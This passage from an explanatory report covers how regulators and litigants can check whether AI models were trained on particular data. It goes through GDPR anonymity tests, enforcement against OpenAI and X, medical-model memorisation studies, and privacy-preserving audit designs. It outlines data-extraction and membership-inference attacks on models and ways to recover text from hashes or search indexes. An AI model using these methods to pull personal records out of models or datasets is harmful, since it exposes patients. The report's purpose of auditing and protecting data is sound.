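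The authority then assesses how likely it is that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model, or obtain them through queries, deliberately or by accident. For the model to count as anonymous, both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The authority considers factors such as how unusual the records are, who has access to the model, and how much time and money an attempt would take. A model might therefore count as anonymous if only a hospital's employees can use it, but might lose that status if it is published for anyone to download.

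The EDPB puts no number on "insignificant". A low rate per answer may not be low enough, because a popular chatbot gives so many answers. A chatbot that revealed an identifiable detail about one patient in one of every million answers on rare skin diseases would expose that patient about five times a year if users asked 5 million such questions annually.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The authority examines how the developer chose its sources, removed or disguised personal data, limited memorisation in training and filtered the model's answers. It also checks whether the developer tested the model against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make it repeat training data. The EDPB warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attack tested. The documentation should ideally include the web addresses of the sources and an account of who ran each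 test and how. If the authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has not met its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted data from the model.

Extraction carries different weight in a regulator's inspection than in a copyright case, because a single extracted passage that identified a patient could defeat the developer's claim that the whole model is anonymous. Failed extraction attempts support that claim, though they prove little about whether the developer used the data.

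In January 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, turned the test into a procedure for developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). A developer that trained on personal data looks for signs of memorisation, such as overfitting. Unless this check clearly shows that the risk is insignificant, the developer attacks its own model and records what it recovers. If it can extract personal data by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, the GDPR applies to the model. The procedure is practical, but the developer chooses the attacks and the people whose data it tries to extract. Testing for data about a thousand celebrities, for example, would reveal little about whether the model had memorised a patient's story from a single case report.

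### A model built on unlawfully used data

An authority that finds a developer unlawfully trained a model on patients' data can fine the developer, limit further processing, or order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that the measure must be proportionate, and that the authority may consider whether retraining the model would correct the violation. How the unlawful training affects later use of the model depends on who runs it and whether it still contains personal data.

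If a developer unlawfully trains a model on personal data and then runs that model while it still retains the data, the authority decides case by case whether the later use is also unlawful. Many developers rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that allows processing without consent if people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. The unlawful training counts against the developer when the authority weighs these interests.

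A company that deploys someone else's model must make its own checks. The EDPB expects it to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a breach. A hospital buying the medical chatbot should ask about the source of the chatbot's training data, and would find it hard to claim it did not know about a published decision.

If the developer anonymises the model before anyone deploys it, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not make its use unlawful. An authority can still punish the training. Anonymisation protects patients, because nobody can recover their records, but it also lets the developer keep a product built on data it had no right to use. It does not help the publisher, because an anonymous model could compete with the publisher's reports just as well.

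The opinion does not analyse the stricter rules on health data, one of the GDPR's "special categories". A developer that trains on health data needs explicit consent or another narrow exception, in addition to an ordinary legal basis. A developer that fine-tuned a model on 20,000 case reports would struggle to claim that it collected health data by accident.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The case began with press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal, describes what followed in its judgment. The Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, then suspended the ban in April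 on conditions. It sent OpenAI two sets of written questions that year and notified the company of the suspected violations in January 2024. OpenAI replied in writing and at a hearing.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had:

- failed to report the data breach to the Garante;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it began;
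- told people too little about the use of their data;
- had no system for checking users' ages;
- not run an earlier information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

The judgment mentions no search of the training data. The Garante did not need one to find that OpenAI lacked a legal basis, because the GDPR requires a company to demonstrate compliance. This approach was far simpler than a technical audit, but it could not show whether OpenAI had used a particular person's data.

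On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the Garante had no authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU base in one country answers chiefly to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the suspected breaches. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. Judge Damiana Colla rejected this argument, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the original one has already made a final decision. She did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

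The law firm ADVANT Nctm argues in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) that the ruling is in practice a defeat on the merits. That is slightly too strong, because the DPC could still investigate the same conduct, and the Garante had already sent the DPC its file on the breaches it considered ongoing. But the ruling lets a foreign developer under investigation in one EU country move the case to another by opening its main EU office there before the final decision. It also leaves other claimants little to cite. The Garante had already removed its decision from its website after the court suspended it in 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

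### Ireland's inquiry into Grok

Many large technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads most of the important cases. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok. It had never used this power before, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The DPC dropped the case after X agreed to permanently stop using the posts it had processed between May and August 2024.

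On 11 April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and whether it had been open about doing so. The inquiry covers only the posts, because X's Irish company controlled them, whereas xAI built the models and trained them on many other sources. The DPC could fine X up to 4 per cent of its global revenue for a breach, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). At the end of 2025 X had answered several rounds of questions, and the DPC was still gathering information. The DPC (2026) has since opened a second inquiry, into sexualised images of real people that users made with Grok.

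Informal supervision by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has produced quicker results. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products before launch. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train models on European members' data. After the DPC raised concerns, LinkedIn reduced the amount of data and the period it covered, and added filters to exclude sensitive material such as trade union content. Meta paused similar plans at the DPC's request in 2024, and improved its notices, objection form and filters. OpenAI showed DPC staff the back end of ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for users, before launching it.

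In November 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop training on information about other people that its Grok Bot agent had gathered, and X suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December the DPC announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train on private messages that AI agents can read. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), the DPC called such training "a serious intrusion" and said it did not comply with the GDPR. These commitments could also protect the publisher's reports, because a doctor might connect an agent to a mailbox that contains them.

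But supervision produces little evidence about past training. The DPC reviews plans, documents and safeguards, and stresses that it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's training or found it compliant. Its fines are slow to take effect because a court must confirm each one. By September 2026, companies had paid barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

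### South Korea's inspection of six companies

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission looked more directly at how developers prepare their data. In March 2024 it reported on six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Korean firm Naver. It found that OpenAI, Google and Meta excluded some websites that collect personal information and filtered their models' answers, but did too little to remove resident registration numbers and other key identifiers before training. It recommended improvements.

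Such an inspection checks the developer's filters but not whether a particular document passed through them. Even a very good filter for identity numbers would probably let the publisher's case reports through, since a report can identify a patient without an identity number.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation should say how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned its training data, so it ought to be much more informative than the public summary. If the documentation is not enough, the Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through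 a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it may ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses a request or answers it falsely risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | Data owner suing in the US | Data protection authority in the EU | EU AI Office |
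|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs to begin | A plausible legal claim | A complaint, a news report or its own suspicion | A need to check compliance or investigate a serious risk |
| Documents | Those relevant to the claim, if the burden is proportionate | Those needed to enforce the GDPR | The developer's technical documentation and related information |
| Training data | Inspection on terms that the judge sets | Access to the personal data in it | Information about its sources and preparation |
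| The model | Queries or weights, if the judge allows | Access needed to investigate personal data | Evaluation, including access to source code |
| Entry to premises | Only through the court | Yes, under national rules | No general power |
| What it cannot do | See evidence that the court reserves for lawyers and experts | Decide a copyright or contract claim | Decide whether the developer infringed copyright in a particular work |

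The Office sent its first information requests in August but has not otherwise shown how it will use these powers. They are unlikely to settle the publisher's question, because the Commission has said, in line with the Act's preamble, that the Office will not examine training data work by work. The Office could check whether a developer left a whole category of data out of its summary, but the publisher might then learn only that the summary was wrong, not whether the missing part included its own reports.

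### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, in November 2025. The part on the AI Act has been in force since July 2026 and mainly delays duties for high-risk systems. The proposed GDPR changes, which matter more for training data, would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train models if they add safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB already accepts legitimate interests as a possible basis, so this would mainly add legal certainty.

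The proposal would also create an exception for special category data that remain in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove any it found or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop the model from revealing them. The exception would help a company that had scraped a few patients' stories along with billions of web pages, but it should not help the maker of the medical chatbot if the developer chose the case reports for their medical content.

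Another change would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If the publisher organised hundreds of patients to send requests to gather evidence for its copyright claim, a developer could refuse them under this rule.

### Where the publisher's complaint stalls

The publisher cannot bring a formal complaint under the GDPR, which gives that right to people whose data are involved. It can still send the passages it recovered to a data protection authority, which may open an investigation. But to interest the authority, the publisher would have to argue that the reports identify patients, and the authority might then ask whether those patients agreed to publication and why the publisher did not report the leak. A company must normally report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless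 the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

The AI Office is no easier to approach, because the Act lets companies that build on general-purpose models formally complain about them but gives data owners no such right. If the chatbot's maker falls below the fine-tuning threshold for publishing a summary of training data, the Office would have to question the original developer, which may never have had the reports.

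The doctors who wrote the reports may be the people best placed to help the publisher. Their names appear on the reports, and a name is personal data, so each doctor can ask the developer whether it holds data about them. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of that data and any available information about its source. The publisher would learn more from one truthful answer naming a hospital's upload than from thousands of membership tests. However, the developer might answer that it removed authors' names before training or that it has deleted the files.

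### Where a patient's complaint stalls

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks the chatbot about her rare disease, and it describes a patient of her age, from her town, with her history. She asks the developer for her data. The developer has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex, and will probably say that it cannot identify her because the report gives no name. She can reply with the report's title and the chatbot's description.

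The developer can search its training data for the title, if it still has the data. Finding her in the model is much harder, as the CNIL acknowledges in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, which calls for "realistic and proportionate solutions". The developer might also claim that the model is anonymous. She could point to the chatbot's answer, but the developer could reply that the chatbot had found the report through web search. The developer holds the test results that might settle the matter.

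The patient complains to the CNIL, which can demand those files if the developer has no EU base. If the developer is based in Dublin, the CNIL passes the complaint to the DPC. A German authority similarly passed on a customer's complaint against Cubic Telecom, an Irish company. One of the company's contractors had mistaken the customer's access request for a deletion request and erased data the customer was trying to obtain. The patient should therefore state plainly that she wants the developer to keep her data until the case ends.

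The DPC will probably look for a settlement. Of the 208 cross-border complaint cases it concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable resolution and only six in a decision. The developer might offer to filter her details out of the chatbot's answers. If she accepts, she gains some privacy, but nobody establishes whether the developer trained on her report or how it obtained the report.

If she refuses, the DPC must investigate, draft a decision and consult the other authorities concerned. Unresolved objections go to the EDPB, and the developer can challenge the result in court. A user who asked Meta for data in 2018 was still waiting for a final decision at the end of 2025. The DPC had issued a preliminary draft that October, and Meta challenged it in court in December.

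## Protecting personal and confidential records in models and in audits

While the patient in Lyon waits for a regulator, the chatbot may keep describing her illness to anyone who asks the right question. An audit can expose her again, because auditors have to handle her report, and often other people's records too.

### Personal data in scraped datasets

Developers that copy the open web also copy personal records, often without knowing it. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions, taken from web archives of 2014 to 2022. They downloaded a random 0.1 per cent, about 12.8 million samples, flagged possible personal details with software and checked identity documents by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. One photograph showed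 an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and illness.

The researchers also estimated how many résumés the collection holds. A keyword search found 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible and seemed to concern real people. They matched 168 of these to someone's online profile on at least three details, such as job title and university. Scaled up, this suggests between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés in the whole collection. The true number is probably higher, because they searched mainly in English and could not match people without a public profile. Some résumés disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

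The curators' download software blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Deleting a picture from the web helps only partly. By April 2025 about a fifth of the links in the sample had stopped working, but the captions were still in the collection, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets more than 2.2 million times. Nobody has shown that a commercial model was trained on CommonPool, but Stability AI used parts of a similar collection, LAION-5B, to train Stable Diffusion. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of its creators replied that this was the hosting website's responsibility.

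### What models trained on health records reveal

A model does not necessarily reveal the records it was trained on. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public research set of hospital records without names. The model reads codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and predicts the codes that come next. The researchers gave it part of a patient's record, with any code that named a sensitive condition removed, and checked whether it predicted that condition. For infectious diseases, the AUC was 0.55 when they supplied only basic details such as age, and 0.74 when they supplied the first 50 codes. An intruder who already knows a lot about a patient can therefore learn more from the model than one who knows little.

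Some of that improvement is ordinary medical reasoning. The model often predicted HIV from a record showing a very low count of a type of immune cell, and a doctor might suspect the same. Its predictions for a 48-year-old with a history of falls are harder to explain, because it predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of its attempts although nothing in the prompt suggested it. To separate reasoning from memorisation, the researchers suggest changing a personal detail, such as the patient's age, and asking again. The model has probably learned a general pattern if the prediction holds for people of similar age, but has probably memorised the patient if a small change makes the prediction fail. They also ran a membership test on 10,000 records and found no statistically significant difference between patients who were in the training data and those who were not.

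Models trained on doctors' notes can leak far more. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors, without removing the names. They then prompted the model with what different people might know about a patient and had it write a clinical note.

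Prompts with public facts such as age and occupation extracted little. Prompts with the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice) produced text copied word for word from the patient's notes in 95.9 per cent of attempts, drawn on average from nearly three separate notes. The model also revealed diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These scores were about 0.3 higher than for similar patients whose notes were not in its training data, so most of the signal came from training.

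These figures overstate the danger in some ways. They count only answers that mentioned the diagnosis, about a third of answers for abortion and HIV. About 36 per cent of the copied tokens were template text, such as lists of symptoms that the patient did not have. The model was also trained on the notes three times and had none of the later training that can make a chatbot less likely to reproduce training text. But doctors often copy old notes into new ones, which probably helps a model memorise passages specific to one patient.

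The fictional publisher's reports contain no patients' names, so nobody can prompt the chatbot with one. But a journal prints the doctors' names, the hospital and often the date, so a neighbour who knows who treated a patient and when could prompt the chatbot with those details instead.

### When being in the dataset is the secret

Ronaghi and colleagues trained a model only on notes from patients who had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV. Anyone who could show that a woman's notes were in the training set would learn that she had at least one of them, even if the model never output anything about her. Showing that someone's records were in the training set would be similarly revealing for a model trained only on records from an HIV clinic.

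How much an intruder learns from a test depends on what they already suspect. The test in the earlier example of 1,000 works detects 20 per cent of used items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If a company ran it on 1,000 employees, of whom one is in the dataset, nearly all the flags would be wrong. But if a manager already thinks it as likely as not that a particular employee is in the dataset, a flag raises the probability to 95 per cent. Even a weak test can therefore harm people whom somebody already has reason to think are in the dataset.

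Patients with rare diseases are the easiest to identify. In a town of 50,000 people, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 will usually have at most one patient, so a report that names both the town and the disease points to that person. Models may also memorise unusual records more readily. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested for this by prompting their model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data, and two of the results worried them. But in both, the diagnosis in the prompt already implied the sensitive condition, so neither is good evidence of memorisation. The risk to patients with rare diseases is clearer from how few people share their details than from any leak researchers have measured. This risk matters legally because the European Data Protection Board's test for an anonymous model applies to every person in the data, rather than to the average person.

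### How an audit can expose data

A test that can prove a report was in the training data can also prove that a patient's information was, if the report identifies her. Anyone who has the text can run the test, and hundreds of libraries have the publisher's reports. Huang, Wu and colleagues, who detect the use of a whole collection from its typical topics and wording, warn that the patterns they use as evidence could also help attackers extract data. The publisher can reduce the risk by reporting only the result for its whole collection. A developer can reduce it with differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the model. This protects the patient, but it also leaves almost no trace of a single report for its author to detect.

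The tests can also require the owner to send its text to the developer it distrusts. To measure the loss on 20,000 reports, the publisher would have to submit them all to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. If the accusation was wrong, the developer would gain a collection it never had. Sending the 1,000 unreleased reports would do more harm, because they are useful for comparison only while no developer has seen them. The publisher should send a sample and get a written promise that the developer will not keep the queries or train on them. If the model's weights are public, the publisher can run the tests on its own computer instead.

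A searchable index of training data helps both data owners and intruders. LAION-5B came with a search tool so that people could find and remove their own pictures, but Hong and colleagues point out that others could use it to gather information about them. Even if an index returns only the number of matches, an intruder who knows how a sentence begins can recover the rest by trying every possible next word and keeping the one that matches. With 50,000 words to try and 20 milliseconds per search, that takes at most 17 minutes per word, or 14 hours for a 50-word passage. A safer index would limit the number of searches and accept only long passages.

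Lawsuits also expose people who are not parties to them, as happened to the users behind the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Several designs can reduce this exposure, but each still requires one party to trust another.

### A neutral expert in a secure room

The simplest design lets one expert see both sides' data. The expert takes the reports on an encrypted drive to a computer that holds the training data and has no network connection, runs the search, and leaves with a list of matches that both sides' lawyers have checked. The check matters because UK Biobank's breach happened in a system that let researchers export results unchecked.

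The expert can read everything, recognise reworded reports and notice when a search has gone wrong. But Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, think such experts are rarely practical. The work requires deep knowledge of AI training and strong security, and the two sides may not agree on anyone they both trust with trade secrets. The paper is about routine audits, whereas in a lawsuit a judge can appoint the expert.

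### Matching 20,000 reports without revealing them

If the two sides cannot agree on an expert, they can compare hashes, the random-looking strings that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. The publisher and the developer could each hash their documents, exchange the strings and look for matches.

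But someone can guess the text and check whether its hash matches. Case reports often open with a standard sentence that gives the patient's age, sex, town and disease. With 100 ages, two sexes, 35,000 towns and 7,000 rare diseases, there are 49 billion possible openings. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would try them all in 49 seconds. The developer could therefore recover the opening sentences of reports it never had.

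Private set intersection prevents this. It lets two parties find the items that their lists share without revealing the rest, as two people might find their common friends without showing each other their address books. Suppose the developer fine-tuned the chatbot's model on 400 million words of medical text. One well-known method works as follows:

1. Both sides run the same program, which removes capitals and punctuation and cuts each document into overlapping runs of ten words. The publisher gets about 20 million runs and the developer about 400 million.
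2. The program hashes each run into a number.
3. The publisher raises each of its numbers to a secret power, *a*. The developer raises its own to a different secret power, *b*. They use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result, and exchange these masked numbers.
4. Each side applies its own power to the numbers it receives. A run that both sides hold ends up as the same number, because (hᵃ)ᵇ equals (hᵇ)ᵃ.
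5. The developer sends back the publisher's doubly masked numbers in their original order, and the publisher looks for them in the developer's list, which it has doubly masked itself.

In a toy version, suppose a shared run has the number 3 and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The publisher raises 3 to its secret power, 4, and gets 12. The developer raises 3 to its secret power, 5, and gets 13. Each then raises the other's masked number to its own secret power, and both get 18.

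The developer cannot check guesses about the reports because it does not know *a*, and the publisher can check only the runs it submitted. Each side would mask about 420 million numbers, which would take one processor core about 12 hours at 10,000 a second. At 32 bytes per number, the two sides would exchange about 14 gigabytes. A 10-trillion-word web collection would be 25,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, so the developer would first have to discard non-medical text.

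If the developer shuffles the numbers before returning them, the publisher learns how many runs match but not which ones. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) uses this kind of variant. Shuffling would suit a first check, but the publisher would need the original order to identify the matching reports. The publisher should also leave out template sentences, because they would match any publisher's case reports.

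The method does not stop either side from cheating on its list. The developer could omit files it took from the publisher, and the publisher could add invented sentences about a named patient to see whether anyone else's records contain them. A neutral person should check both lists, but would need to see much less than an expert running the whole search.

Paraphrase defeats this kind of matching. A report might contain the sentence "She developed a rash two days after eating figs", and the developer's copy might read "Two days after she ate figs, a rash appeared". The two sentences share no run longer than three words, so they have no ten-word hashes in common. Light editing does less damage. If someone changes 40 scattered words in a 1,000-word report, about 590 of its 991 ten-word runs still match, but changing every tenth word leaves no matches.

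MinHash, the shortcut for finding near-duplicates, tolerates more editing but also depends on shared wording. If only 5 per cent of the five-word runs survived, the settings described earlier would catch about six reports in a million. When Huang, Wu and colleagues paraphrased conversations between doctors and patients, they kept the medical content and private details but removed the verbatim match, so the audit finds nothing even though the patient is as exposed as before. Newer protocols, such as *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026), can match items that are close but not identical, but matching by meaning requires software that can interpret text.

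### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip that the machine's owner cannot look into. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run a language model inside one to compare confidential texts by meaning. In one of their examples, two banks hold lists of suspicious accounts, one describing a "customer making sub-$10k deposits" and the other an "account splitting deposits below threshold". Ordinary set intersection would not match these entries, although they describe the same trick.

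The publisher and the developer could agree on a matching program to run on the chip. Before sending the chip their encrypted data, each would check that it is running that program. Each sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip hashes the loaded program and signs the hash and the random number together, using a secret key built into the hardware. Each side checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old response.

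This check, called remote attestation, proves which program ran but not that the developer supplied all its data. Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He leave out side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. A developer that hosts the machine would be well placed to try one, so the machine should run elsewhere. The language model could also repeat confidential text in its answers. Duddu and He train their model to resist this and add a monitor that rewrites suspect answers. The publisher needs only a list of report numbers, so it could forbid any other output.

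Reading documents takes more computation than hashing them, but the program could first pick out documents on the same rare disease and compare only those. The program would also produce false matches, because two doctors may independently describe the same patient, so an expert would have to read the disputed pairs.

### Training records that an auditor can check

All these designs compare the reports with whatever data the developer supplies. To show that those data produced the model, the auditor needs a training transcript, which contains the data in training order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved during training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out this idea. It rules out simply repeating the training, because this would cost as much as the original run and developers would not hand over their data.

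*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes checks that need less computation. Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes into one number, which determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the documents. Changing a single character would produce a different order, so the developer cannot later present a cleaned-up dataset as the one it used.

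The auditor then tests the saved copies of the model. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it and gradually forgets it, so each copy should do best on the documents it was trained on just before it was saved. Measuring this on 1 per cent of the data adds about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor repeats only that part and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

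The researchers tried this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They found the same pattern of memory and forgetting in models of up to 1 billion parameters. They could detect a developer that skipped 5 per cent of a stretch, or that joined the start of one training run to the end of another to hide the second run's earlier training data. Hidden extra data is harder to find, because the auditor cannot test documents it does not know about. Repeating a stretch exposed an addition of 5 per cent computer code, but the auditor has to pick the right stretch. Choi and colleagues accept that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, because it misses small additions. In a 3-trillion-token run with 18 saved copies, the publisher's reports would be about 0.01 per cent of one stretch.

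The checks also require the auditor to see the training data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the auditor only hashes and load the full data on to an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust. A developer that did not save the records during training cannot create them afterwards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could prove that its model was trained on a particular dataset, and that the dataset contains none of the publisher's reports, without showing anyone the data or the weights.

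ZKAudit, built by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, does this for small models. The developer publishes commitments, which are hash-like values that fix the data and the weights without revealing them, and a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a program, such as a search for certain works. The developer runs it on the hidden data and returns the answer with a proof that it ran correctly. Costs started at $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system. The proof does not guarantee that the answer is useful, because a program that looks only for exact copies will miss paraphrased reports.

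Language models are far larger. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that proving how a model was trained is much harder than proving that a finished model produced its answers, because training is long, often random and far more complex. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer first commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. The table compares the resources this takes with the figures they collected for earlier systems.

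| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | 1,000 | The training | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| Simple statistical model | 41,000 | Training with differential privacy | 100 hours |
| Image classifier (ZKAudit) | 3.5 million | One training step | 5.5 minutes |
| Image classifier | 10.1 million | One training step | 15 minutes |
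| Language model (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | The loss on one 512-token text | 2.2 minutes |

At 15 minutes a step, proving an 18,000-step run like that of Choi and colleagues would take six months, even if each step took no longer for their model, which is 12 times as large. Liang and colleagues handle much larger models only because they prove something much smaller. They also calculated their times by adding up separate measurements of the model's main operations, rather than timing a complete proof.

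Their method would give the publisher a loss that the developer could not falsify, without giving the publisher access to the weights. However, the developer would see every text, and proving the loss on all 20,000 reports would take one graphics processor about 59 days. The publisher would still have to work out what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the reports, and confirm that the chatbot runs on the committed weights.

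Other systems try to link a model to its data with less computation. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that a model came from an authorised dataset without proving every training step, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to the data's origin. These would help an honest developer show a hospital that its model was trained on approved records, but it is harder to show that the developer used no other data. An owner also cannot force an uncooperative developer to produce a proof, as Huang, Wu and colleagues point out.

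### An audit of the medical chatbot

Fine-tuning takes far less computing than initial training, so an expert could repeat all of it. The publisher could propose that a neutral expert do this on an isolated machine, using the developer's declared fine-tuning data, settings and starting model. The expert would check that the result closely matches the chatbot's weights, search the data for the publisher's reports with both hashes and a language model, and disclose only the titles of matching reports. The developer would not receive the publisher's text, and the publisher would not see anyone else's records.

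If the developer removed the reports from the declared data, the repeated run might reveal the omission, since 20 million words would be 5 per cent of the fine-tuning set. Choi and colleagues detected an addition of that size, but they had added computer code to web pages. They tested adding more of the same kind of text only at 50 per cent. The expert should therefore measure how far the weights move when 20 million words of other case reports are added to the declared data, and compare that with the mismatch in the repeated run.

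## Deciding who must prove that data were used

An inspection can be inconclusive, for example because the developer has deleted files or the expert finds only a weak trace, but the judge must still decide the case. The burden of proof determines who loses when the judge remains unsure, and courts normally place it on the person making the accusation. In a dispute over training data, that person rarely holds the evidence. Partly because such evidence was lacking, Advocate General Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer Like Company's questions about training.

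Lawmakers can change such outcomes without changing what copyright protects. They can give owners a right to see the developer's records, as two American bills would. They can also create a presumption of use, under which a court treats a work as used once the owner shows some sign of use, unless the developer proves otherwise. French law already helps authors with a similar presumption, treating the person named on a published work as its author until someone proves otherwise. Maurel (2026) explains this in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*, his report on a French bill that would extend the technique to AI.

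### The French bill, phrase by phrase

Six senators filed the bill in December 2025. The version the Senate adopted (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026) would add one article, L. 331-4-1, to the Intellectual Property Code. Its phrases translate roughly as follows:

| Phrase | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Unless proved otherwise" | The developer can rebut the presumption |
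| "in any civil dispute" | The presumption has no place in a criminal trial |
| "the work or object protected by copyright or a neighbouring right" | Performers, producers and press publishers benefit as well as authors; patients and holders of trade secrets do not |
| "is presumed to have been used" | The judge takes use as a fact, but still has to decide whether it was lawful |
| "by the provider of the AI model or system" | The owner can sue the chatbot's maker, the company that trained the underlying model, or both |
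| "where a sign relating to the development or deployment of this system" | The sign can come from how someone built or used the system |
| "or to the result it generates" | The sign can also be an answer from the chatbot |
| "makes this use likely" | The judge has to find the use likely, not certain |

Several phrases in the French bill on AI developers' use of copyrighted works come from the Conseil d'Etat (Council of State), France's highest administrative court, which also advises Parliament on bills. The first draft presumed that a developer had "exploited" the work. In its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* of 19 March 2026, the Conseil d'Etat recommended "used" instead, because exploitation in French law includes reproduction, which only the EU may define. Under that wording, a developer that fails to rebut the presumption can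 still win by showing that the text and data mining exception covered its use.

The Conseil d'Etat also proposed naming both model developers and firms that build applications on their models. A firm that builds on someone else's model may never have handled the disputed works, but it could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability.

The main legal question was whether France may legislate here, and the Conseil d'Etat found no obstacle. The EU has harmonised copyright and AI regulation, but it generally leaves rules of evidence to national law. The Conseil d'Etat cited Sanofi Pasteur, a 2017 case in which the EU's Court of Justice considered how a patient could prove that a vaccine had caused an illness. That judgment supports the bill less than the citation suggests, because it allowed judges to infer a cause from circumstantial evidence but not to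 treat a fixed list of facts as automatic proof. It does not bind copyright law directly, since it concerned a product liability directive that puts the burden of proof on the injured person. It still gives French judges a reason to weigh each piece of evidence on its merits.

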